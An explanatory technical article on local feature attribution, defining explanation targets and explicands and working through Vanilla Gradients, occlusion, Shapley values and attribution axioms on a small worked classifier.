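# Local feature attribution as a function of an explanation target and an explicand, with Vanilla Gradients as the simplest case

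## Classifiers, gradients and the question an attribution answers

Local feature attribution is a way of explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. It takes one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and scores each part by how much it mattered to the output. The models are often neural networks, functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why a particular application was refused. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, Sarpong and Commey (2026) state the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?"

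They distinguish attribution from two broader ideas, interpretability and explanation. They define interpretability as how far a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Explanation includes much more than scores, such as rules and comparisons with similar cases. Attribution is narrower and splits one prediction into contributions from the features. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods can be read causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers seldom state these assumptions.

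### What a classifier takes in and puts out

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a list of numbers called features. For a loan application, the features might be income and age. For a digital photograph, they are the brightness values of the pixels, and for a text, they are the words converted to numbers.

The output is also a list of numbers, one per class. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, includes three photographs that Molnar ran through VGG-16, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. The network gave "greyhound" a probability of 35% for a picture of a dog, "soup bowl" 50% for a bowl of ramen, and "eel" 70% for an octopus. The predicted class is the one with the highest number, and it can be wrong, as it was for the octopus. An attribution for the octopus picture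 would concern the network's prediction of "eel", not what the picture actually shows.

Classifiers of this kind usually arrive at their probabilities in two stages. The first stage produces a raw score for each class, which can be any real number, positive or negative. This score is the class's logit, written z. The second stage is a function named softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities:

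p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_C))

Here C is the number of classes and k is the class in question. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. A larger logit always gives a larger probability, so the ranking of the classes stays the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

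One small classifier serves as the example from here on. It has two features, x₁ and x₂, and three classes, A, B and C, with these logits:

z_A = 2x₁ + x₂
z_B = 2x₂
z_C = 0

These coefficients are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short, whereas a real network would learn its coefficients from data. The example input has feature values (1, 1).

| Class | Logit at (1, 1) | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
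|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 1 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| B | 2 | 7.39 | 0.260 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

The exponentials add up to about 28.47, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The logits (3, 2, 0) therefore give probabilities of about (0.705, 0.260, 0.035), and the predicted class is A. (The middle probability is closer to 0.2595, but writing 0.260 keeps the total at one.) At the input (1, 3), the logits are instead (5, 6, 0), and the predicted class is B.

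### Partial derivatives, gradients and backpropagation

Many attribution methods use partial derivatives. For a function that takes several numbers and returns one, the partial derivative with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed.

For example, the function h = (x₁ + 2x₂)², which is unrelated to the classifier, equals 3² = 9 at (1, 1). Moving x₁ from 1 to 1.01 gives 3.01² = 9.0601, a rise of about six times the step, so the partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 6. The same calculation for x₂ gives 12. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives, here (6, 12). It depends on the point as well as the function. At (0, 0) it is (0, 0), and a tiny step in either direction barely changes h.

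Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. A neural network is a long chain of simple steps, each with a derivative that is easy to write down, and backpropagation multiplies these derivatives together using the chain rule. Estimating the gradient by nudging one feature at a time would be slow because each feature would need its own run of the network, and VGG-16 takes in 150,528 numbers per image.

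To differentiate h, the program first runs forwards through its two steps, computing u = x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 and then h = u² = 9, and stores the value of u. It then works backwards from the result. The derivative of u² is 2u, which is 6 at this point. The derivative of u is 1 with respect to x₁ and 2 with respect to x₂, so the derivatives of h are 6 × 1 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12. The same method works with many steps and many features, and the backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation needed for the forward pass.

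Engineers mostly use backpropagation to train networks. They compute how the error would change with each of the network's parameters and adjust the parameters accordingly. Gradient-based attribution holds the parameters fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the explanation target with respect to the input. Vanilla Gradients, the simplest such method, returns this gradient as the attribution scores.

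The definition requires the function to return one number. A function that returns three numbers has three gradients, one for each. The small classifier returns three logits, or three probabilities, so "the gradient of the classifier" does not yet identify a single gradient.

### One prediction or the whole model

Local explanation differs from global explanation, which concerns a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives an individual patient's diagnosis as an example of what a local method explains.

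Linear regression gives a simple example of the difference between global and local attribution. It multiplies each feature x_j by a coefficient w_j and adds up the products. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the coefficient w_j as a natural global attribution and the product w_j x_j as a natural local one. If a model of house prices adds 20,000 for every garage, the global attribution for garages is 20,000, but the local attribution is 0 for a house that has none.

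With less regular models, local and global explanations can differ in more awkward ways. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), which explains a prediction by a set of sufficient features instead of by scores, gives the example of a loan decision. Income is a good local explanation for one applicant if others with the same income would very likely get the same decision, whatever their age. Income alone may still be a poor guide to the model as a whole if the model's decisions elsewhere depend on combinations of features.

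Whether a global or local explanation is more useful depends on who needs it. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), global methods help check that a model picks up clinically relevant features across patient populations, while local methods identify the features behind a single prediction. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) similarly distinguishes a system's developers and validators, who care about its general behaviour, from the people who operate it or are subject to its decisions, who care about the particular case.

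Averaging local scores over many inputs to get a global picture can lose information, as Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their features were patterns of activity inside the model, rather than words, and a second network had separated these patterns out. They trained two small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was favourable, and scored the features with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Then they switched features off in 100 sentences and measured how much this shifted the language model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

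Among the features active in a sentence, the sentence's own (local) scores correlated weakly with the direction of the shift, at 0.144 for one classifier and 0.094 for the other. The averaged scores correlated negatively, at −0.311 and −0.438. For the size of the shift, the averages did no worse than the local scores with the first classifier and clearly better with the second. Local scores therefore had an advantage in this experiment only for the direction of the shift. A feature that usually pushes towards praise may push the other way in a particular sentence, which an average cannot show.

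### Mattered to what number?

Whether x₂ counts in favour of class A at the input (1, 1) depends on how we measure support for A. Raising x₂ from 1 to 2 with x₁ fixed changes the logits from (3, 2, 0) to (4, 4, 0). The logit of A rises by 1, but the probability of A falls from 0.705 to about 0.495 because the logit of B rises by 2. A's lead over B, measured as the difference between their logits, falls from 1 to 0.

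One person can therefore say that x₂ supports A and another that x₂ counts against A, and both can be right about the same model at the same input, because they are talking about different numbers. Using the predicted class instead does not settle the disagreement, since "A" is a label and has no rate of change.

Definitions of attribution often don't specify which output is being explained. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a local feature attribution as a vector containing each feature's estimated importance for the prediction. With three classes, "the prediction" could mean the winning label, all three probabilities or one of them. Textbooks can be imprecise too. Molnar's chapter *Saliency Maps* introduces Vanilla Gradients as the gradient of a loss function, but its recipe a few lines later uses the gradient of the class score.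 Elsewhere, the chapter interprets the sign of such a gradient as the direction in which the class probability would change. These three descriptions aren't equivalent, since even in the small classifier a logit and a probability have different gradients with respect to x₂.

An attribution can explain quantities other than logits and probabilities. Covert and colleagues studied 26 methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it from the input, and sorted them partly by the quantity each method tracks. Many track the model's output for a class of interest, sometimes converted into log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the class's probability to the probability of everything else). Some track the loss on that input, which measures how far the output was from the true label. A feature that raised the probability of "eel" for Molnar's octopus would then count as harmful because it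 made the prediction less correct. Others track the loss averaged over the whole dataset, which makes them global, so whether a method is local or global depends partly on the quantity it explains. Covert and colleagues note that the scores of one such global method, SAGE, are the average of the scores that a local method, LossSHAP, gives to individual inputs.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, likewise says that anyone reporting an attribution for a language model should state, among other things, whether the score behind it was a logit, a probability, a loss or a log-likelihood. Nguyen presents the classifier as the easy case because it has a single output to explain. That seems to understate the difficulty with classifiers, given what happens to x₂ above, though generating text one piece at a time does add further choices.

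Careful experimenters make attribution methods explain the same quantity before comparing them. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this for each classifier, and they warn against comparing the scale of scores between their two classifiers, where the quantities differ. However, their scores explained the output of a small classifier they had trained on the language model's internal features, while the effect of switching a feature off was a change in the language model's own logits for two words. This difference, rather than a fault in the scores, may explain some of the weak agreement they report.

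### The explicand, and a definition with two inputs

The input whose features a method scores is called the "explicand", which distinguishes it from the other inputs at which the method may evaluate the model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use the term in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* but do not claim to have coined it, and it may be older.

The word "explicand" looks like a relative of "explicandum", which the dictionary.com entry *explicandum* traces to the Latin *explicare* and defines as a term or statement to be explained. Philosophers know "explicandum" from Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which De Benedetto (2023) describes as the transformation of an inexact concept, the explicandum, into a more exact one. In machine learning, however, an explicand is already an exact list of numbers, and we want to explain what the model does with it. In the running example,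 the explicand is the point (1, 1), written x^e.

Sundararajan and Najmi treat the model as a function f that returns a single real number, which for classification is the score of one class. Sarpong and Commey similarly take f to be the logit of a chosen class. In both cases, someone has chosen which output to explain before attribution begins.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) make that choice part of the definition in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, which introduces a technique named COCOA. In the paper's notation, a local feature attribution method, φ, takes two inputs, the explicand and an explanation target function, γ, and returns a score for each feature of the explicand. The function γ reduces the model's behaviour to one number. They had reason to make the target explicit because they wanted to explain networks that turn an image into a long list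 of numbers without class names, where no single entry is the obvious one to explain.

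## How an explanation target reduces a model's output to one number

Lin and colleagues write the target function in full as γ_{f,*}. It assigns a real number to every input x that the model accepts. The subscripts list what stays fixed as x varies: f is the model, and the asterisk stands for anything else the target requires, such as the class whose probability it returns. A model of house prices already returns one number, so f itself can serve as the target with no further items. A target for a network without named classes may require many items, since it can compare x with collections of other images.

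Lin and colleagues call these items "parameters", meaning only that they stay fixed during one explanation, not that training adjusts them.

### Why one number

Each output has its own gradient, so explaining every output would give six scores for the small classifier and about 150 million for VGG-16. Someone who asks which features mattered wants one score per feature, so they would still have to pick one gradient or combine several.

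Lists of numbers also have no natural order. The classifier's output is (0.705, 0.260, 0.035) at the input (1, 1) and (0.245, 0.665, 0.090) at (0, 1). The first list is higher for A and lower for B and C, so neither output is larger overall. We therefore can't say that a feature raised the output until a function turns each list into a single number.

Reducing the output to one number loses information. If γ is the probability of A, then γ is 0.7 for both the outputs (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0.3), so no attribution of γ can show that a feature moved probability from B to C.

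### The probability of the predicted class

The first target that Lin and colleagues define is the predicted probability of the explicand's predicted class:

γ_{f,x^e}(x) = f_c(x), where c = argmax_j f_j(x^e)

Here f_j is the model's probability for class j, and argmax_j gives the class with the highest probability. The explicand x^e determines the class c, which is why x^e appears among the subscripts. The other input, x, is any input at which we want to evaluate the target.

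In practice, a program runs the model once on the explicand and stores the predicted class c, which is A in the running example. The target γ is then the probability of A for any input. At (0, 1), the logits are (1, 2, 0) and the classifier predicts B with a probability of 0.665, but γ still returns the probability of A, which is 0.245.

Writing x instead of x^e in the argmax gives a different function. The class can then change from one input to the next, and the target becomes max_j f_j(x), the highest probability at x. The table compares this target with the one that keeps the class fixed.

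| Input | Predicted class | Fixed target (probability of A) | Moving target (highest probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| (0.5, 1) | A and B tie | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| (0, 1) | B | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| (1, 3) | B | 0.268 | 0.730 |

The moving target measures the model's confidence in its own prediction, whichever class it predicts. This can be worth knowing, but it is a poor guide to why the model chose A. Lowering x₁ from 1 to 0 changes the prediction from A to B and lowers the fixed target by 0.46. The moving target drops by only 0.04, so a reader relying on it might conclude that x₁ hardly matters.

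Software can make the slip easy to miss. TruLens' *Quantities of Interest*, a documentation page for a library that explains neural networks, describes a built-in target called MaxClassQoI for "the maximum-predicted class". This target takes a maximum over the model's output without receiving the explicand, so it appears to be a moving target, although its name could suggest either kind. The difference affects methods such as Integrated Gradients, which evaluate the target at inputs far from the explicand.

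### Gradients at the explicand

Vanilla Gradients returns the same scores for both targets as long as one class, c, has a strictly higher probability than every other class at the explicand x^e. The probabilities change continuously with the input, so c remains the most probable class throughout a small region around x^e. In that region, the highest probability is the probability of c, so the two targets are equal and have the same gradient at x^e, if the gradient exists.

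The size of the region doesn't affect the gradient. In the small classifier, A is ahead of B whenever 2x₁ + x₂ is greater than 2x₂, which simplifies to x₂ < 2x₁. Starting from (1, 1), we can lower x₁ to 0.5 before B catches up, but the gradient describes the effect of much smaller steps.

The argument fails when two classes tie for first place, as A and B do at (0.5, 1). The fixed target is then undefined, because argmax returns two classes. A program that takes the first of the tied classes will explain A, but it would have explained B if B had been listed before A.

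The moving target has a value of 0.4683 at the tie, where x₁ = 0.50, but no gradient. Raising x₁ to 0.51 puts A ahead and increases the highest probability to 0.4733, a slope of about 0.5. Lowering x₁ to 0.49 puts B ahead and also increases the highest probability, to 0.4727, a slope of about −0.44. Because the two slopes differ, the graph of the moving target against x₁ has a sharp V at the tie, and the derivative doesn't exist there.

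A program will still return a gradient when the largest values are tied. According to *torch.amax*, a documentation page for the neural network library PyTorch, the function amax divides the gradient evenly between tied values. The function max does the same when it searches all the values at once, but when it searches along one dimension it passes the whole gradient to a single element. A thread on PyTorch's user forum, *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*, gives the example of the list (1, 1), for which the gradient of the maximum is (0.5, 0.5) with PyTorch's own function and (1, 0) with Python's built-in max.

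In the running example, the gradient at the tie is about (0.498, −0.190) for the probability of A and (−0.439, 0.279) for the probability of B. An even split gives their average, about (0.030, 0.045). This is the gradient of half the combined probability of A and B, so the scores describe why the input is not in class C, which is not the intended question. Exact ties are rare in trained networks because their coefficients are seldom round numbers. However, the small classifier has a three-way tie at (0, 0), and all-zero inputs are often used as points of comparison.

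### Crossing a decision boundary

Near misses are more common than ties. The inputs at which the predicted class changes form the decision boundary, which runs through (0.5, 1) in the running example. Consider two explicands on either side of it, each with its own predicted class as the target:

| Explicand | Target | Value at the explicand | Gradient at the explicand |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 1) | probability of A | 0.473 | (0.499, −0.190) |
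| (0.49, 1) | probability of B | 0.473 | (−0.438, 0.279) |

Both scores change sign even though the two explicands are almost identical and so are the classifier's three probabilities. The value of the target also barely changes, because A and B have nearly equal probabilities at the boundary. The signs change because of the subscript x^e in γ. Moving the explicand over the boundary replaces the target function with one that slopes the other way.

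For instance, a lender's model might give one applicant a 0.501 probability of being accepted and a nearly identical applicant a 0.501 probability of being refused. Income could then get a positive score in the first explanation and a negative score in the second, because the explanations concern opposite outcomes. A reader could wrongly conclude that the model treats income inconsistently, even though it treats the two applicants almost alike. Using "accepted" as the class for both applicants would remove the discrepancy.

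Researchers who test whether explanations are stable have to allow for this effect. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) study attacks that slightly change an image to alter its attribution. They define a model's attributions as vulnerable if such a change produces dissimilar scores while the predicted class remains the same. If the class were allowed to change, an attacker could often succeed just by pushing an image over the decision boundary, and the result would be little evidence about the attribution method.

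Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, has a similar safeguard in its implementation of Max-Sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation can change under slight perturbations of the input. Users can choose to discard cases in which the perturbation changes the prediction. This option is off by default, so a user who recomputes the predicted class for every perturbed input could mistake a change of target for instability in the explanation.

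### Choosing the class

The predicted class is a natural explanation target because it requires only the model and the explicand, and explaining it shows what led the model to its prediction. Other common targets are the true label, used to show what in the input supports the correct answer, and any other class that interests the user.

Suppose the true label of the input (1, 1) is B, so the classifier's prediction of A is wrong, and C is a rare but dangerous condition that a doctor wants to rule out. A simple way to measure a feature's influence is to set it to zero and record the change in the target. Covert and colleagues list this removal method as Occlusion in their survey.

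| Target | Value at (1, 1) | With x₁ set to 0 | With x₂ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (predicted class) | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.787 |
| Probability of B (true label) | 0.260 | 0.665 | 0.107 |
| Probability of C (doctor's choice) | 0.035 | 0.090 | 0.107 |

x₁ is evidence for the predicted class, and x₂ is weak evidence against it. For the true label, x₁ is evidence against and x₂ is evidence in favour. Both features count against C. An engineer who wants to correct the mistake would learn more from the attributions for the true label, but a person affected by the decision would probably want those for the predicted class.

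The true label is often unavailable. When a bank decides on a loan application, it does not know whether the applicant will repay, and a hospital uses a classifier partly because the diagnosis is uncertain. Using the true label as the explanation target therefore suits developers, who have labelled test data, better than the people who use the model later. When the model is right, the true label is also the predicted class, so both targets give the same explanation.

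Some methods base the target on the loss for the true label instead of on its probability. Covert and colleagues write the target of LossSHAP and CXPlain as the negative loss, so that informative features raise it. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, this is the logarithm of the true label's probability. If B is the true label, the target is −1.35 at (1, 1), rises to −0.41 when x₁ is set to 0, and falls to −2.24 when x₂ is set to 0 instead. The directions match the second row of the table, but the relative sizes differ. x₁ has more than twice the effect of x₂ on the probability, but their effects on the logarithm are nearly equal in size.

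INVASE, another method in their survey, averages the loss over the labels that could have occurred for the input, weighted by their probability. This makes sense when identical inputs can have different outcomes, for example when two patients have the same symptoms but different diseases.

Letting the user choose the class is the most flexible option. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) write y for the "target class of interest" and attach it to both the function that scores the class and the attribution method, so a reader can always tell which class the scores concern.

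Explanations can be easier to interpret when the class is chosen in advance. One of their datasets contains 77,227 images of skin lesions, about 80% of them benign and the rest malignant. A reasonably accurate classifier would predict "benign" for most of these images. If every explanation used the predicted class, a positive score would usually mean evidence that the lesion was benign, but it would mean evidence of cancer whenever the classifier predicted "malignant". If every explanation used "malignant" instead, a positive score would always mean evidence of cancer.

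With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so anything that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The gradients for the two classes therefore differ only in sign, and a reader who knows which class the scores concern can reverse the signs to get the explanation for the other. With three or more classes, reversing the signs no longer converts one class's explanation into another's. In the table above, the changes for B are not the changes for A with their signs reversed, because some of the probability goes to C.

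A target can also measure how similar the model's whole output is to its output at the explicand, which avoids having to choose a class. Covert and colleagues describe two methods that do this, L2X and REAL-X. The target is γ(x) = −ℓ(f(x), f(x^e)), where ℓ is a loss that increases as the two outputs become less similar. γ again depends on the explicand, which now supplies all the probabilities instead of a single class.

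This target works for L2X and REAL-X because they search for a small set of features that is enough to produce a similar output. It would be useless for Vanilla Gradients because every feature would get a score of zero. With cross-entropy as the loss, the target is highest when the two outputs are equal, as they are at the explicand, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at its maximum. Lin and colleagues' definition allows any real-valued function of the input as an explanation target, but a given attribution method may not produce useful scores for it.

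### Quantities of interest

The idea of explaining an explicitly chosen number is older than the term "explanation target". In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick called such a number a "quantity of interest" in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, a paper on automated decisions. They define it as a property of a system's behaviour over a distribution of inputs. They measure a feature's influence by replacing its value with one drawn at random from the values it normally takes, independently of the other features, and calculating how much the quantity changes.

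The main example is an imaginary moving company that uses a classifier to choose employees. The classifier approves 20% of female applicants, and an analyst wants to know whether it discriminates by gender. Gender is correlated with the ability to lift heavy weights, so the analyst cannot use simple correlations to determine which of the two the classifier uses. Randomising gender does not change the share of women approved, but randomising lifting ability increases women's hiring by 20%. The classifier therefore relies on lifting ability, which may have a legal justification that gender would lack.

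The quantity in this example is the share of women approved, which is defined for a group rather than a single applicant. Datta and colleagues also consider the difference between two groups' approval rates. They prefer it to the ratio of the rates, used in American employment rules, because the ratio becomes unstable when few people are approved. Their older definition is broader than Lin and colleagues' explanation target, which takes one input at a time and so cannot express a comparison between groups.

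Datta and colleagues had already used a fixed class to explain decisions about one person. They fix the class that the person actually received, then replace one feature with a random value. The feature's influence is the probability that the new prediction differs from that class. They call the feature pivotal when it does. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the data, and the classifier predicts A at the explicand (1, 1). Replacing x₁ gives (0, 1) half the time, where the prediction is B, so the influence of x₁ is 0.5. Replacing x₂ gives (1, 0) half the time, where the prediction is still A, so the influence of x₂ is 0.

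This version needs only the predicted labels, so it suits someone who can query a system but cannot see its probabilities. According to DataResponsibly's *sharp.qoi.FlipQoI*, which documents a later implementation, the quantity was originally meant for two classes but also works directly with more. But using only labels completely hides the small effect of x₂ on the probability of A, because that effect is never enough to change the prediction. A gradient method cannot use this target, because it equals 1 wherever the model predicts A and 0 elsewhere, and so is flat except where it jumps.

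Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, adapted the idea to gradients by requiring the quantity of interest to be a continuous and differentiable function from inputs to real numbers. This is almost exactly γ. They describe the quantity as identifying the question that an explanation addresses, and they pair it with a "distribution of interest", which identifies the inputs that the explanation is about. In the notation used here, the influence of feature i is

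χ_i(γ, P) = ∫ (∂γ/∂x_i)(x) P(x) dx

This is the partial derivative of γ averaged over inputs x drawn from the distribution P. If P contains only the explicand, the average is the gradient at that point, which is the result of Vanilla Gradients. If P covers all images of cats, the average describes what the network generally responds to in cats. The class must then be chosen in advance, because there is no single explicand whose prediction could determine it.

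Leino and colleagues also allow the features to be units inside the network instead of pixels. In one example, the quantity was VGG-16's probability for an image's correct label, "sports car", and the two most influential units in a middle layer responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When they changed only the quantity, to the probability of "sports car" minus that of "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the car's hard top, which a convertible lacks.

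They also tested how well influence averaged over a class represents individual images. For five randomly chosen classes, they switched off features in order of influence and recorded how quickly the network's score for the class fell. For units inside the network, the order based on the class average worked almost as well as one calculated separately for each image. It worked clearly worse for pixels, which is unsurprising because a dog's face can be anywhere in a photograph. A distribution of interest is therefore more useful for internal features than for the pixel scores that most local attribution methods produce.

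A later form of the definition splits the target into two steps. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) defines the quantity of interest as q(f(x)), where the model f turns the input x into a list of numbers and a differentiable function q turns that list into one number. It examines, for example, why BERT prefers "is" to "are" for a missing word. TruLens uses the same form and also lets users write their own q. Both the fixed class and the moving class fit this form, since q can select a fixed entry of the list for the former or the largest entry for the latter. The notation q(f(x)) does not show whether someone chose q by looking at a particular explicand, but the subscript x^e in Lin and colleagues' notation does.

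Covert and colleagues use another name, "model behavior", for the second of the three choices that define a removal method. The other two are how to remove features and how to summarise the results. Model behavior is a function of a set of features, and its value is the model's output, or a loss, when only those features are available. Calculating it requires first choosing an explicand and a way to remove the other features. Lin and colleagues' target does not include a removal rule, so the same γ can be used both when removing features and when taking gradients.

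## How an attribution map turns a target and an input into scores

An attribution map φ takes a target function γ and an explicand x^e and returns one score for each of the d features:

φ : (functions from inputs to real numbers) × (inputs) → ℝ^d

The score of feature k is φ_k(γ, x^e). Lin and colleagues write the number of features as the size of the input space, which ordinarily means the number of possible inputs. With two real-valued features, there are infinitely many possible inputs but only two scores, so d is a clearer symbol for the number of features.

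The first argument of φ is the whole function γ, not just its value at the explicand. Knowing only that the probability of A is 0.705 at (1, 1), we could not divide the credit between x₁ and x₂. We need to know what γ does at other inputs, and attribution methods differ largely in which inputs they use. In this notation, the earlier method of setting each feature to zero in turn is

φ_k(γ, x^e) = γ(x^e) − γ(x^e with feature k set to 0)

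For the probability of A at (1, 1), the scores are about (0.461, −0.082). The method evaluates γ once at the explicand and once for each of the d features, for a total of d + 1 evaluations.

In software, φ is a routine that accepts another function as its input. Lin and colleagues describe wrapping the model in γ to use a new target, then passing the result to an existing attribution method. Zeroing requires only that γ has a value at every altered input, but gradient methods require γ to be differentiable, so a particular φ may be undefined for some targets. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) allow for this in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* by giving each method its own domain.

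### The explicand's two roles

When the target is the probability of the predicted class, the explicand appears twice in φ(γ_{f,x^e}, x^e). In γ it determines the class, and as the second argument of φ it is the point whose features receive scores. The definition allows these two points to differ.

The small classifier predicts A at (1, 1) and B at (1, 3). Either point can supply the class, and we can score the features of either point by setting them to zero:

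| Point that supplies the class | Target | Scores at (1, 1) | Scores at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | probability of A | (0.461, −0.082) | (0.221, −0.519) |
| (1, 3) | probability of B | (−0.406, 0.153) | (−0.221, 0.623) |

An ordinary explanation of the predicted class uses the same point for the target and the input, which gives the top left and bottom right entries. The other two entries are also useful. For example, the scores for A at (1, 3) show that this input did not get the class that (1, 1) got mainly because its x₂ is high. Someone refused a loan might similarly ask why their application failed when a neighbour's succeeded.

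Separating the two roles also removes the misleading sign changes that occur when the predicted class changes. Between (1, 1) and (1, 3), the score of x₂ rises from −0.082 to 0.623 in the ordinary explanations, but falls to −0.519 with the class held at A.

### Linearity

Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of targets equal the same weighted sum of their scores. For any targets γ₁ and γ₂ and any numbers a and b,

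φ(aγ₁ + bγ₂, x^e) = a φ(γ₁, x^e) + b φ(γ₂, x^e)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) states this property for a weighted sum of two networks. It also applies to two targets taken from one network, because φ takes functions as input, regardless of their source. Setting features to zero is a linear method because each score is the difference between two values of γ.

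The probabilities of A, B and C add up to one at every input, so their sum is a constant target. Setting a feature to zero does not change a constant, so every feature scores zero for this target. By linearity, each feature's scores for A, B and C must therefore add up to zero. These scores are 0.461, −0.406 and −0.055 for x₁, and −0.082, 0.153 and −0.071 for x₂.

People often discard the signs of the scores when drawing a heat map, but this breaks linearity. Without signs, the scores of x₁ for A and B sum to 0.867. But the combined probability of A and B changes by only 0.055 when x₁ becomes zero, because most of the probability lost by one class goes to the other. Sarpong and Commey define the gradient method both with and without signs. Their comparison table marks it as linear, which is correct only for the version with signs.

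### Completeness

A complete method divides a known total among the features. In Lin and colleagues' notation,

φ_1(γ, x^e) + … + φ_d(γ, x^e) = γ(x^e) − b₀

where b₀ is a baseline value. For methods that compare the explicand with a single baseline input x^b, b₀ is γ(x^b). Lin and colleagues list Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT among the complete methods, and note that a method which is complete for class probabilities has the analogous property for other targets.

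Zeroing one feature at a time is not complete. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input, the probability of A rises from 0.333 to 0.705, a difference of 0.372. The two scores for A add up to 0.379, which is close only by chance. The probability of B falls by 0.074, but its scores add up to −0.253.

The mismatch arises because this method measures the effect of x₁ only while x₂ is present, and the effect of x₂ only while x₁ is present. We can correct it by starting at the baseline and restoring the features one at a time, in every possible order:

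| Order | Probability of A at each step | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.333 → 0.787 → 0.705 | 0.454 | −0.082 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0.333 → 0.245 → 0.705 | 0.461 | −0.089 |
| Average | | 0.457 | −0.085 |

The changes in each row add up to 0.372 because the middle value cancels, leaving only the difference between the two ends. The same cancellation happens for any γ, so the method is complete for every target we can evaluate at these inputs. The averages are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share the proceeds of a joint project among its participants.

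Completeness lets Lundstrom and Razaviyayn interpret the size of a score as the amount that the feature contributed to the change in the target between the baseline and the explicand. This matters most when people use the model's output as a number, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of a model that sets insurance premiums. They also recommend a baseline at which the target is close to zero, so that the scores divide up almost the whole output. The all-zero input is not such a baseline in the small classifier, because it gives A a probability of one third.

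However, completeness constrains only the total. A map that always gave the entire difference to x₁ would be complete for every model but explain none of them. Even well-designed methods can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two features, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values give each feature half. Both methods are linear and complete, and they concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

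### Implementation invariance

Different networks can compute the same function. For instance, a network with more adjustable numbers than it needs may produce identical outputs for every input under two different settings. Sundararajan and colleagues call an attribution method implementation invariant if it always gives the same attributions for networks that compute the same function.

Any attribution map φ that depends only on γ and x^e gives the same scores for two networks that return the same output at every input. The two networks compute the same function f, so the target γ built from f is also the same. We therefore apply φ to the same γ and x^e in both cases and get the same result.

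The two-argument definition requires more than implementation invariance. Two models might assign A the same probability on every input but divide the remaining probability differently between B and C. They compute different functions, yet an attribution of the probability of A must give them the same scores.

The proof does not guarantee equal scores for two networks with identical final outputs when γ comes from a hidden layer, as Lin and colleagues' definition allows. The networks can have different hidden layers and therefore different targets. Code can also depart from the mathematics, because a program receives γ as a series of instructions. Two series that compute the same function may return different gradients where the function has a sharp corner, as PyTorch's max and Python's max do for tied values.

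An attribution method is invariant if networks that compute the same function always give the same scores. A method can be invariant even if it calculates the scores from a network's internal workings. Backpropagation, for example, uses every weight in the network, but the gradient it calculates depends only on the function.

### Methods that need the network's internals

DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Guided Backpropagation fail this test. They also send a quantity backwards through the network, but they replace the ordinary rules of differentiation with their own.

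- DeepLIFT compares each unit in the network with its activity at a baseline input. Under its "Rescale" rule, the multiplier for a unit is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of the target. At each unit it divides the amount received among the unit's inputs, in proportion to what each contributed.
- Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative ones wherever they pass backwards through a ReLU, a common network component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

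A small example shows what can go wrong. The logit of A exceeds the logit of B by 2x₁ − x₂. Let the target be the amount by which this lead exceeds 0.5, or zero if it does not. Here are two ways to build it:

Version 1: ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5)
Version 2: ReLU(ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5) − ReLU(x₂))

The two versions are equal whenever neither feature is negative. If 2x₁ is at least 0.5, the inner ReLUs in the second version change nothing, and if it is less, both versions return 0. At (1, 1) both return 0.5, and at the baseline (0, 0) both return 0.

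| Method | Scores for version 1 | Scores for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting each feature to zero | (0.5, −1) | (0.5, −1) |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
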